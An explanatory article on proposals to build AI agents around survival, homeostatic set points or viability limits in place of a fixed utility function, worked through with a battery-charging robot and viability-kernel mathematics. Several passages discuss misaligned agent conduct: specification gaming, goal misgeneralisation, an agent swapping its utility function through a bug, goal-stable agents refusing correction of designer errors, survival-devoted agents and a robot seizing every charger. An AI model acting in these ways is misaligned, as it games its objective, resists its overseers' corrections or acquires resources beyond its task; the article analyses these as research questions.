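# Survival and homeostasis as objectives for AI agents, in place of a fixed utility function

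## Utility functions and what might replace them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model with a web browser. Theorists usually describe an agent as a maximiser. Someone gives it a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it picks the action it expects to score highest. A smaller body of work, with roots in physiology and cybernetics (the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines), starts from living things. An animal keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water within the range in which its body works, and dies if it fails, though nobody gave it a utility function. Several researchers have proposed building artificial agents in the same way, replacing the utility function with continued operation or the regulation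 of some internal quantity.

### Utility, expected utility and reward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the standard theory with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each of these figures is an expected utility, the average of the utilities an act might lead to, with each one weighted by its probability:

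EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Five is more than four, so a maximiser takes the umbrella.

Now change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, with dry and free-handed at the top and wet at the bottom. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, and the advice flips. A designer who ranks every outcome correctly can therefore still get the wrong behaviour by misjudging the gaps between them. (Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes nothing.)

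Decision theorists today mostly treat the numbers that a utility function assigns to outcomes as a record of an agent's preferences. If those preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, numbers that represent them are guaranteed to exist. The theory doesn't require the agent to be selfish or to care whether it survives, so a utility function can favour giving money away or dying for a child.

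Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses a version of utility called reward. An agent acts step by step, receives a number at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total over time. Designers usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The discounted total over a whole run serves as the utility of that run. Reward differs from a utility function in that it shapes the agent during training, and the trained agent need not contain any representation of it.

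Critics of this picture often describe the utility function as "specified" and "fixed". A function is specified if a person chose it, or chose the procedure that computes it, before the agent began to act. It is fixed if nothing the agent experiences afterwards changes it. A change in what the agent pursues doesn't prove that its function has changed, because a fixed function can assign a high number to "a meal while hungry" and a low one to "a meal while full". An agent with that function will seek food before it eats and ignore food once it is full.

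*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion article in the same encyclopedia on rivals to expected utility theory, lists four challenges to the theory: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. These challenges concern what counts as a rational preference, whereas the survival proposals concern what an engineer should build an agent to do.

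### Two ways for an objective to go wrong

The specification problem is the difficulty of writing down an objective that, when pursued, produces what the designer wants. The umbrella case is a small example with three outcomes. Real tasks have far more, most of which the designer never thought about. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the objective that the designer did not foresee.

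Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the specification is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which a trained system competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides the usual illustration. An agent learned to play a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always in the same place. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully past the obstacles to the old spot.

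The word "competently" is essential to the definition. An agent that fails in an unfamiliar level because it has lost its skill is a separate case, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralisation. The coin agent kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have a flawed objective that also generalises badly.

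### Homeostasis and essential variables

The alternative vocabulary comes from Walter Cannon and W. Ross Ashby. Cannon, an American physiologist, coined "homeostasis" in the 1920s for the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady while its surroundings change. Claude Bernard had put forward the idea in France about fifty years earlier. Ashby, an English psychiatrist and cybernetician, later defined survival in a way that engineers could use, and he built a machine to demonstrate homeostasis.

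Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) reasons that there should be an objective difference between a live horse and a dead one, since they sell for different prices. Ashby based this difference on "essential variables", a small set of quantities closely tied to survival and to one another. Systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a man soon dies if his drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has no significant effect. An experimenter can find these variables without any prior theory of the animal by disturbing one quantity after another and observing which disturbances fade and which keep growing until the animal has turned into something else. Ashby defines survival as behaviour that "takes no essential variable outside given limits".

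A simple robot can show what follows from these ideas. It moves along a corridor of numbered cells, and its battery holds a charge from 0 to 100. At 0, the robot stops permanently. Moving one cell uses 2 units of charge, and waiting for one step uses 1. A charger at cell 0 adds 10 units per step, up to 100. Charge is the robot's only essential variable.

Suppose first that the designer awards points for parcels delivered along the corridor. An agent that maximises those points will value charge only as a means of making deliveries. It will recharge when a flat battery would lose it more deliveries than the trip to the charger would, and it will run its battery flat on a last delivery if that delivery earns enough points.

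### Four replacements

Writers on biologically inspired agents often conflate four proposals, which is easy to do because animals combine all four. Natural selection produced bodies that rebuild themselves and stay alive by keeping certain quantities near preferred values and within survivable limits. A machine's designer has to choose which of these features to include.

**Keeping variables at set points.** A set-point agent has a target value for each internal variable and acts to reduce the variable's distance from that target. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, call this distance the drive and define an event's reward as the amount by which it reduces the drive. If the robot's charge has a set point of 70 and drive is plain distance, the drive at a charge of 40 is 30. One step of charging lowers the drive to 20, which gives a reward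 of 10. At a charge of 70, the same step raises the charge to 80 and gives a reward of −10. The agent therefore goes to the charger when its charge is low, fills up to about 70 and then stays nearby, because any trip down the corridor would move the charge away from its target.

Yoshida and colleagues present this as an answer to where rewards come from, a question that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves to the designer. The answer is partial. The designer no longer scores food or chargers but still has to choose the set point and how to measure distance from it, and the agent still tries to maximize reward.

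**Staying inside limits.** Ashby's definition of survival contains no best value. Any charge above 0 satisfies it, and 90 is no better than 30. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) traces the approach back to Ashby. It calls the states that respect all of an organism's limits its viability region, also known as the viable set, and treats death as an irreversible exit from that region. It distinguishes death from dying, which happens while the organism is still inside. For example, the robot at cell 10 with a charge of 15 is running normally, but it is already dying because it needs a charge of 20 to get back, and no choice of actions will save it.

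A survival agent's objective counts only whether, or for how long, it keeps running. Such an agent would be indifferent to its exact charge as long as it could still get back to the charger with some left. From cell 10, it needs at least 21 units to do that. With a full battery, it can go as far as cell 24 and return with 4 units left, but a trip to cell 25 would bring it back with exactly 0. Within those limits, the objective gives it no reason to prefer one course of action to another, so it might deliver parcels all day or never leave cell 0.

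Whether an agent values surviving for ever or surviving as long as possible affects what it does once the robot can no longer be saved. At cell 10 with 15 units, an agent that counts only whether it runs for ever has no reason to prefer one action over another. One that counts steps will stand still, since it can run for fifteen more steps by waiting but eight at most by walking towards the charger.

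**Maintaining one's own organisation.** The charging robot keeps its battery level above zero, but it doesn't make its battery, mend its motors or replace a worn wheel, whereas a living cell does the equivalent of all three. Biologists use the word "autopoiesis" for this kind of self-maintenance, in which a system continually produces and repairs the parts and processes it consists of. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) want artificial agents to have something like it. They start from the observation that an embodied agent's sensors, its actuators (the parts that carry out its actions) and even its rule for choosing actions are part of the world it acts on, so events can damage them. They call such an agent mortal if there are states from which it can never act again and from which no outside reset rescues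 it. Simulated agents in reinforcement learning "die" constantly, but they aren't mortal in this sense because the program puts them back at the start.

Their paper also shows how easily one proposal can turn into another. Christov-Moore and colleagues begin with the autopoietic drive of organisms to regenerate themselves, but they then define homeostasis as a condition in which the agent actively maintains its "integrity" and makes entry into a terminal state as unlikely as possible. They define integrity, in turn, as the extent to which the agent avoids terminal states. This objective is very close to staying inside limits, and a machine could meet it without producing any of its own parts. The framework is a proposal, with an outline of how one might study such agents using reinforcement learning.

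**Being selected by persistence.** The last replacement gives the agent no objective. Suppose an engineer starts with a thousand robots that need recharging, each with a random control program, and replaces any robot that stops with a slightly altered copy of one that is still running. After enough rounds, most of the robots will visit the charger, although no program contains a set point, a limit or a numerical value for staying alive.

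Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, reports a small simulation of this kind. A controller with twenty parameters steers a simulated body around a dish until its internal clock runs out, which happens twenty times more slowly near food. A mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller then takes over the same body. The controller receives no reward and has no access to its own remaining lifetime. Where finding the food required local sensing, the selected populations spent between 68% and 86% of their time near it over three runs, compared with about 40% for the best constant push that used no sensors. In an easier version of the dish, selection settled on a steady backward push that kept the body just inside the food region without sensory steering, which Shkolnikov had not intended.

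Ashby had described organisms in much the same terms in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), in a passage that the mailing-list post *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems* reproduces. He wrote that two billion years of attrition had removed the forms that could not survive, and that eyes, roots, shells and claws show its effects.

How far this removes the objective depends on whether one considers only the controller or also the population and the environment. Shkolnikov concedes that persistence still acts as a fitness criterion for the population as a whole, and claims only that the active controller neither contains nor receives a behavioural goal. Someone also chose to make the clock slow down near food rather than elsewhere. In the robot corridor, the designer makes the same kind of choice by placing the charger, and could make the robots gather at cell 30 by moving it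 there, without changing any control program.

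## Reasons for giving up a specified utility function

Researchers who want to replace utility functions disagree about what is wrong with them. Some object to the function's usual shape, some to a goal that never changes, and others to a goal set by someone else. Roboticists have a more practical concern, that a machine working alone has to keep itself charged. These objections don't all favour the same replacement, and two that people often use to support set-point agents actually count against them.

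### Extremes from adding things up

Suppose a warehouse robot has thirteen hours a day to divide between delivering parcels and clearing the floor. Write d for the hours it spends on deliveries and c for the hours it spends clearing, so that d + c = 13. The designer thinks deliveries matter somewhat more, and chooses

U = 3d + 2c

An hour of deliveries earns the robot 3 points and an hour of clearing earns 2, however many hours it has already spent on either. The robot therefore delivers parcels for all thirteen hours, scores 39, and never clears the floor. It would do the same if deliveries earned only 2.01 points an hour.

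Now suppose the designer chooses

U = 3√d + 2√c

The square root is a concave function, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. If the robot starts with thirteen hours of deliveries and moves one of them to clearing, it loses about 0.4 points and gains 2. Each further hour it moves gains less and loses more. The best division is nine hours of deliveries and four of clearing, which scores 13, compared with 10.8 for deliveries alone.

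Concavity also reduces the effect of the designer's mistakes. Suppose the designer means to give both tasks a weight of 2 but enters 2.1 for clearing. With the linear formula, the robot does nothing but clear the floor, but with square roots it spends only about twenty minutes a day more on clearing than intended.

Advocates of homeostatic agents have this contrast in mind when they warn that an agent maximising a weighted sum will increase whichever quantity is easiest to increase and sacrifice the rest. But the formula with square roots is also a utility function, so a designer can accept the example as a reason not to add objectives linearly and still specify a utility function.

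Concavity also doesn't give the robot a point at which to stop. A fleet with 13,000 working hours will spend 9,000 on deliveries and 4,000 on clearing, but more hours would always raise its score. To make a robot stop, the reward needs a ceiling. If deliveries earn nothing more after six hours and clearing earns nothing more after four, a robot with 13 hours has no reason to work the last three. Homeostatic reward goes further and penalises the robot for overshooting. None of these formulas gives any time to a task the designer forgot, such as keeping the fire exits clear. A concave sum can also be the wrong choice when partly finished work is worthless, because it can favour two half-built bridges over one complete bridge.

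### The wrapper argument

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions the assumption, common among writers on AI risk, that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a single final goal. An AGI is a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. In the usual picture, the goal sits in an outermost loop that decides which of the system's abilities to use and when. nostalgebraist calls this loop a wrapper. A system whose final goal is to make paperclips wins at chess by running a chess routine, because the goal contains no information about how to play chess. The wrapper can switch the routine on or off, but nothing that happens inside the routine can change the goal.

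Human beings don't seem to pursue a fixed goal. Some people who grew up eating meat come to care about animals and give it up. Some believers who organised their lives around serving God lose their faith and have to find another purpose. Some couples have children partly because they expect parenthood to change what they value. Humans outstripped the other apes without a "wrapper", a fixed goal that directs the rest of the mind, so nostalgebraist sees no reason to think that intelligence requires one and asks why we should expect training to produce one. The answer matters for safety because a machine without a wrapper might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, as people are.

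One reply in the comments on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* is that unstable goals tend to stabilise. In its example, a woman called Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Alice and the werewolf want different things, and each wastes effort undoing the other's work. Alice would do better if she could chain the werewolf up, and both would do better if they agreed on a compromise and kept to it. So an agent with changing goals has a reason to fix them, even if its present and future selves disagree about which goal to fix. The example works because Alice dreads the change, whereas a couple who hope that parenthood will alter their values don't want to restrain their future selves.

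*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues instead from the training process. It supposes that trainers score an agent by some measure R in a vast range of environments, many of them unlike anything the agent has met. Habits that raise R in one environment will fail in another, and training will correct each failure until the agent represents R explicitly and pursues nothing else. A critic in the comments points out that an agent with quite different goals could work out the scoring and earn the same scores, so the scores alone can't show which agent the trainers have. The critic adds that an agent might use a general ability to devise strategies for new situations as a tool, without that ability governing everything else. The defender concedes that real training would produce an imperfect stand-in for R, but expects the stand-in to improve as the environments grow more varied. Neither side has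 an experiment to settle this.

Experiments on language models test the narrower question of whether current systems behave as though they had one stable set of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that they do, and that larger models do so to a greater degree. They had models choose between pairs of statements and found that a utility function could represent the choices. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes the claim with a harder test. It uses ladders of statements in which each rung improves on the one below, and compares every rung with the same thirty other statements. A coherent model should pick the higher rungs more often. A model that prefers A to B, and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A, has circular preferences, which no utility function can represent. The study found that current models were less coherent than the earlier work had suggested, and that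 a model's reasoning affected its coherence more than its size did.

A model's stated preferences may also have little to do with how it acts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a consistent gap between the two across a range of recent models, although the tests excluded the latest frontier models because of cost.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally put each question to a model at least thirty times and divided its error into a part that was the same each time (squared bias) and a part that varied (variance). Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would show up as bias. In the models they tested, variance's share of the total error grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. Larger models in one family were more consistent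 than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

These results make it less likely that the models' ordinary mistakes come from steady pursuit of the wrong goal. They are weaker evidence about whether the models have a goal at all, since a chess player who cares only about winning will still blunder in different ways in a difficult position. The frontier models in the study date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Some narrow systems do have a wrapper. The game-playing program AlphaZero uses search to choose every move with the fixed aim of winning, so the claim that no known agent works this way is true, at most, of general agents.

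Even if nostalgebraist is right, the wrapper argument gives little support to set points. It favours agents that can revise what they care about, and an agent can have a body to look after without being able to do that. A robot whose designer has fixed its target charge at 70, for example, has a goal that no experience will change. Among the things people pursue, food, warmth and safety come closest to a permanent top-level goal. A conversation may persuade someone to become vegetarian but is unlikely to make them indifferent to eating, although hunger strikers and martyrs show that people can override even these drives.

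### What a fixed goal is good for

Defenders of utility maximisation regard its rigidity as an advantage. The usual illustration offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die, and he can see that the man who took the pill would kill them. Any agent that judges the future by its present utility function can reason in the same way about a change to that function. In the jargon, it is stable under self-reflection. (A better-known defence holds that others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences through a series of losing trades.)

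Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this reasoning holds. They describe a chess-playing agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on the case, suppose that good chess earns 0.6 per step and careless chess 0.1, and that the discount factor is 0.9, which makes a steady reward worth ten times its size. Keeping the old function is then worth 6. What the agent does depends on how it values the replacement:

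| How the agent judges the future | Value of replacing the function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By whichever function it will have then | 10 | It replaces the function |
| By its present function, without foreseeing that its play will get worse | 6 | It is indifferent, and may replace the function by accident |
| By its present function, foreseeing that its play will get worse | 1 | It keeps the function |

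Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for the agent in the bottom row leaves its goal essentially alone, even when the agent can modify itself in any way. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that common learning methods don't meet the conditions for this result. Model-free agents learn what to do without predicting or evaluating future scenarios. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, doesn't predict how a modification would change the agent's later behaviour. A learned reward function might even assign high reward to the change. Keeping the goal stable therefore takes a carefully designed maximiser as well as a utility function.

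Everitt and colleagues wanted to rule out, among other dangers, an agent that swaps its goal for a trivially easy one and from then on strives only to survive. In their account, an agent becomes devoted to survival when its goal system breaks down.

The other half of the defence is that maximisers are easier to analyse. A participant in the discussion of *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* argues that if a mind may rewrite its own goals, anything a theorist establishes about it now may later become false, including that it has no overall goal. The same participant admits that no theorem shows that maximisers are the only stable agents. Satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough, may be stable too, and an agent that only has to stay within its limits is a kind of satisficer. But survival is a difficult objective for an agent that can copy or rebuild itself, because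 it has to decide which of the results counts as itself before it can prefer that one's survival.

Stability also preserves any errors the designer made in the utility function. An agent that would refuse Gandhi's pill would also refuse to have those errors corrected. One response, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have developed, is to build an agent that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from evidence. If such an agent is 95% sure that fetching coffee would please someone but sees a 5% chance that it would be a catastrophe, it will wait and find out more. It still maximises expected utility, but nobody has to specify in advance which outcomes are good.

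### Borrowed goals

If a thermostat fails to keep a room at 20 degrees, the failure matters only to the people in the room, whereas a bacterium that fails to find sugar dies. Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves going, think this difference decides whether a system has goals of its own. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, describe autonomous systems as the product of processes that sustain their own identity in precarious conditions. Barandiaran and Moreno look to metabolism for the origin of purposes and of the norms by which a function can succeed or fail.

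Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. The dogmas, which Abel and colleagues identified in 2024, are that theorists formalise the environment and neglect the agent, treat learning as a search for one best solution, and reduce every goal to a single reward number. Hamidi and Deacon write that when an engineer supplies the reward, the agent's "normativity is borrowed, not generated". Adding a reward for curiosity doesn't change this, since an engineer designed that reward too.

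Hamidi and Deacon then apply the same test to homeostasis. Set points explain where an animal's rewards come from, but the set points came from evolution, which can begin only once there are things that maintain and copy themselves. They argue that the explanation is complete only when it reaches a physical system that does work to preserve the conditions of its own existence. They admit that they haven't shown how such a process could give rise to evolution inside a brain, and that it wouldn't by itself explain human agency.

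By this standard, a robot built to keep its battery at a target charge has a borrowed goal, and so does a robot that earns points for delivering parcels. The argument supports building machines that maintain themselves, but it doesn't support using set points or limits chosen by a designer. It is also about what makes something an agent, whereas someone who buys a delivery robot wants it to have the buyer's goals. And it isn't obvious that a goal must start inside an agent to belong to it, since a child whose parents taught her to love music still loves it. An enactivist can answer that the child's life can go well or badly for her, and that the robot has nothing comparable.

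Hamidi and Deacon also have a formal objection to single-number rewards. Bowling and colleagues (2023) proved that a reward function can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One of these, Independence, says that if an agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. Consider an animal that must keep its average risk of death at or below 2% a day. Foraging brings in 10 units of food at a risk of 4%, and resting brings in none at no risk. The animal prefers resting every day to foraging every day, because foraging every day breaks the limit. But it prefers tossing a coin each day to choose between them over resting every day, because the coin toss brings in 5 units on average at an average risk of exactly 2%. These preferences violate Independence, and a reward function can't reproduce them because it values the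 coin toss at the average of foraging and resting, so it can never rank the coin toss above both.

The violation of Independence comes from placing the limit on average risk. An animal that treated each death as a fixed loss would satisfy Independence, and would always forage or always rest unless the two were exactly equal in value. A designer can write a survival goal in either way. The paper's other formal objection is that the products of evolution violate the axiom requiring every pair of outcomes to be comparable, because nothing ranks grass against grasshoppers. This objection is weaker, since a designer only has to rank the outcomes open to one agent, and can do so without ranking species.

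### Machines that feed themselves

In 1961 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot that works alone on a distant planet, collecting uranium ore, and gets a greater reward the more it collects. It runs on a fungus that grows there, and if it can't find enough it stops working. Toda called it the Solitary Fungus Eater. He thought psychologists would learn more by studying a complete creature that had to see, move, handle objects and decide what to do next than by studying each ability separately. Pfeifer (1994), in *The “Fungus Eater Approach” to Emotion*, named a set of experimental robots after Toda's and used them to study the foundations of emotion.

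David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, brought the problem closer to engineering in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997), which examines robots that alternate between working and refuelling. A simple rule for switching between the two could multiply the size of each deficit by the strength of the cue that something nearby could reduce it. With a charge deficit of 40 and a faint signal of 0.2 from a distant charger, the robot's tendency to recharge is 8. If it still owes its owner 30 units of ore and can see a promising rock, with a cue of 0.5, its tendency to work is 15, so it keeps mining. If it then passes a charger with a cue of 0.9, its tendency to recharge rises to 36 and it stops to recharge, although its battery is no lower than before.

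Robots like these need to keep track of their energy, but that doesn't mean they should value survival for its own sake. Toda's robot is rewarded for collecting ore. Suppose a gentle schedule yields 5 kilograms a day for a hundred days, and a hard one yields 12 kilograms a day for fifty days before the robot breaks down. A robot that maximises ore will choose the hard schedule and collect 600 kilograms, while a robot that maximises its own lifespan will choose the gentle one and collect 500. An owner who can afford a replacement will prefer the robot that maximises ore.

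Energy limits any unattended machine. A robot that leaves too little charge for the trip back to its charger will get stranded, whether its designer wanted it to deliver parcels, collect ore or last a long time. Even when the robot can take this limit into account, its designer still has to decide whether one last delivery is ever worth running out of charge.

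## Keeping a system within limits: viability theory

A robot can be within its limits but have no way of staying there, like the one at cell 10 with 15 units of charge. Viability theory is the branch of mathematics used to work out which states a system can survive from, and what it has to do to survive. According to *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011), it began in 1976 as an attempt to translate the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. Necessity became a set of limits the system must respect, and chance became the range of ways it might move. The theory's engineering applications include landing an aircraft and steering a small submarine.

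### Limits and motions

A state, written x, lists everything about the system that affects what can happen next. For the charging robot, the state is its distance d from the charger and its charge c. The viable set, written K, is every state with a charge above 0 in the robot's case. K could be written as a crude utility function that equals 1 for states inside K and 0 for states outside it.

F(x) is the set of motions open to the system at x. If time passes in steps, F(x) lists the states that could come next. At distance 5 with 12 units of charge, the robot can wait (distance 5, charge 11), move towards the charger (distance 4, charge 10) or move away from it (distance 6, charge 10). The whole problem then fits on one line:

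next state ∈ F(x), with x ∈ K at every step

The symbol ∈ means "is a member of". F(x) can contain several possible next states, while an ordinary equation of motion allows only one. The agent selects among these states by choosing an action.

*The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) calls a set of states viable if at least one possible future from each state in it stays in the set, and invariant if every possible future does. Invariance is impossible for the robot, because it can always stand in the corridor until its battery runs out.

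### Nagumo's tangency condition

In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a way to test whether a set is viable without following any path into the future. A system well inside the set can move a short way in any direction without leaving it. A system on the boundary must move inwards or along the boundary. In Aubin's notation, a system with velocity f(x) has to satisfy

f(x) ∈ T_K(x) for every x in K

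where T_K(x) is the set of directions that point into K or run tangent to it at x. The set has to include its own boundary, and the velocity must vary continuously and not grow too fast as the state gets larger. When an agent can choose between motions, at least one of those in F(x) has to pass the test.

To apply this to the robot, we can let it move smoothly at any speed up to one cell per step, with its charge draining at a rate of 1 plus its speed. We count a charge of exactly 0 as inside K. Away from the charger, a robot with no charge is on the boundary of K, and every motion points out of K because its charge falls whatever it does, so K isn't viable.

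The smaller set of states in which c is at least 2d passes the test, which requires only one motion that keeps the robot in the set when it is on the boundary, where c equals 2d. If the robot heads for the charger at full speed, d falls by 1 per step and c falls by 2, so it stays on the boundary. Every other motion takes it out of the set. For example, if it stands still, c falls while d stays the same.

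### The viability kernel and how to find it

The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K forever. It is also the largest viable set inside K. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) points out that any viable set a designer finds is therefore part of the kernel. The states at cell 0 form one such set, since a robot there can stay and charge. A very cautious designer could stop searching after finding it.

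For the original robot, which moves in whole cells and stops at a charge of 0, the kernel consists of the states with c greater than 2d. The robot can stay indefinitely only at the charger, the journey there uses 2 units per cell, and it must arrive with some charge left. In a corridor of fifty cells, numbered 0 to 49, K has 5,000 states and the kernel has 2,550. In the other 2,450, almost half of K, the robot is still running normally but will run out of charge whatever it does.

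A computer can find these states without anyone working out the formula:

1. Start with every state in K.
2. Delete each state from which every action leads outside the set that remains.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

The first round deletes the states with 1 unit of charge, except at the charger, because waiting uses that unit and moving needs 2. The second round deletes the states with 2 units of charge, again except at the charger. Waiting would leave 1 unit, a state the first round deleted, and moving would leave none. The third round deletes the states with 3 units at cell 2 and beyond, but keeps the one at cell 1 because the robot can reach the charger from there with 1 unit left. At cell 5, the first ten rounds delete the states with 1 to 10 units, and the state with 11 remains. The last deletion comes in round 98, at the far end of the corridor.

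The intermediate sets are also useful, because the states that remain after k rounds are those from which the robot can last at least k more steps. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) calls this set the viability kernel until time k. With a finite number of states, the procedure must stop, since every round except the last removes at least one state. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, gives a computer-checked proof that procedures of this kind end with the largest set that meets the condition.

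Once the designer has the kernel, the rule for staying alive is to take only actions that lead to another state in it. Aubin and colleagues call the resulting list of permitted actions a regulation map. At distance 5, the robot's list is:

| Charge | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 10 or less | None |
| 11 | Move towards the charger |
| 12 to 14 | Move towards the charger, or wait |
| 15 or more | Any |

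With 11 units, the robot has to set off at once. With 12, it can wait for one step and then has to set off. In general, the robot's options depend on its spare charge, c − 2d. Moving towards the charger leaves the spare charge unchanged, waiting lowers it by 1, and moving away lowers it by 4, because the step uses 2 units and the journey back then needs 2 more. The robot may do anything that leaves it at least 1 unit spare.

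### Silence inside the kernel

When the robot is at distance 5 with 60 units of charge, every action is permitted, so knowing the kernel isn't enough to choose one. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* notes that someone still has to decide how to select an action at each step.

The robot could carry on with whatever it is doing until the limits force a change, a rule Aubin and colleagues call the inertia principle. If it left the charger with a full battery, it would walk as far as cell 24 and only then stop or turn round. It could instead keep as much charge in reserve as possible, in which case it would never leave cell 0. Under either rule, the robot would survive for ever without delivering any parcels.

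A designer who wants deliveries can use the kernel as a filter. From the actions the kernel permits, the robot chooses the one it expects to lead to the most deliveries. Unlike a robot that only maximises deliveries, it will never drain its battery to make one last delivery. But the designer still has to write a delivery score, and the filter catches only the mistakes in that score that endanger the battery. If the score rewards stacking parcels against the fire exits, the robot will stack them there while keeping its battery charged.

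Viability theory doesn't rank the actions that keep a system within its limits, which has some appeal for people who worry about agents that push one quantity to an extreme. A survival agent with 60 units and a clear route to the charger gains nothing by collecting more. But the theory doesn't rule out collecting more. A robot that seized every charger in the building would remain in the kernel, just as an idle one would.

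A small simulation in Tsiokos's paper illustrates how little the kernel reveals about what an agent can do. The agent moves on a ring of positions, and the paper measures how much its choices can affect where it ends up two steps later. In one version, the effect of a move depended on when the agent made it. Removing this dependence on timing cut the measure from 1.66 bits to 1.12, but the kernel had 64 states in both versions.

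### Mapping the ways to die

The robot can choose between actions, but many models of living things follow fixed equations, so F(x) contains a single motion and the starting state determines what happens to the system. In May 2026, McShaffrey and Beer published viability space decomposition, a method for dividing the states of such systems by whether they lead to death and which limit the system crosses first. They tried it on three simple cell models, which they didn't intend as descriptions of real cells.

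In the first model, a cell contains two kinds of molecule, each of which speeds up the production of the other from food. The cell dies if the concentration of either falls below 0.1, and it bursts if their combined concentration exceeds 20. McShaffrey and Beer simulated the cell from a million starting points. Some cells survived and settled at concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7, and the rest died by breaking one of the three limits. The cells that burst were heading for the same steady state as the survivors, but their combined concentration exceeded 20 on the way. An analysis based only on where the equations eventually lead would have counted them as safe.

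McShaffrey and Beer use Nagumo's idea of tangency to find the boundary between surviving and bursting. At one point on the bursting limit, the cell's path runs along the limit and then turns back to safety. Tracing that path backwards in time gives a curve that separates cells that survive from cells that burst. They call this curve a mortality manifold. They find the boundary between two causes of death similarly, by tracing back from a point where the cell would cross both limits at once.

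In their second model, the cell can move along a line towards whichever food it needs more. They ran a million simulations on each of nine slices through the space of starting states. The geometric calculation then revealed two thin lethal regions that hadn't shown up in any of the slices, right beside states from which the cell survives. Engineers who test an agent only by running it many times could similarly miss some of the ways it can fail.

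The third model has two cells that affect each other through the by-products they release. The first cell can't maintain itself alone, but the second can if it starts with enough of its molecule. When the cells are together, both survive if they start within a certain range of states. If one dies, different equations apply to the other, and whether it survives depends on its state at that moment. A complete analysis therefore needs a separate map for every combination of agents that might be alive. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion, although McShaffrey and Beer suggest that treating identical agents as interchangeable could reduce the work.

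### Computing a kernel in practice

A program can check every state of the robot because its charge comes in whole units, but temperatures, speeds and concentrations vary continuously. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) uses kernels to plan paths that a racing car will always be able to continue. It explains that no computer can run the exact procedure on continuous variables, because the procedure involves operations on arbitrary sets. Programs use a grid of sample points instead. In the standard method, due to Patrick Saint-Pierre, the answer approaches the true kernel as the grid becomes finer and the time steps shorter.

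On any actual grid, Saint-Pierre's method may make a dangerous error. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) warns that the method works from the outside in, so the set it produces generally includes some states that aren't viable. For example, suppose the robot's program records charge in multiples of 5 and rounds up. If the robot has 15 units and waits for one step, it has 14 left, but the program records 15 and so calculates that the robot can wait in the corridor forever. Rounding down instead is safe but wasteful, because every step then appears to use 5 units and the program won't let the robot go beyond cell 19 even with a full battery.

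Engineers often approach the same problem through reachability analysis. They calculate the backward reachable set, which contains the states from which failure is unavoidable, and the remaining states form the kernel. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) presents a method that is conservative at any grid resolution, because it can only overestimate the backward reachable set. It also gives each state a number for how securely the system meets its requirements, while older methods give only a yes or no.

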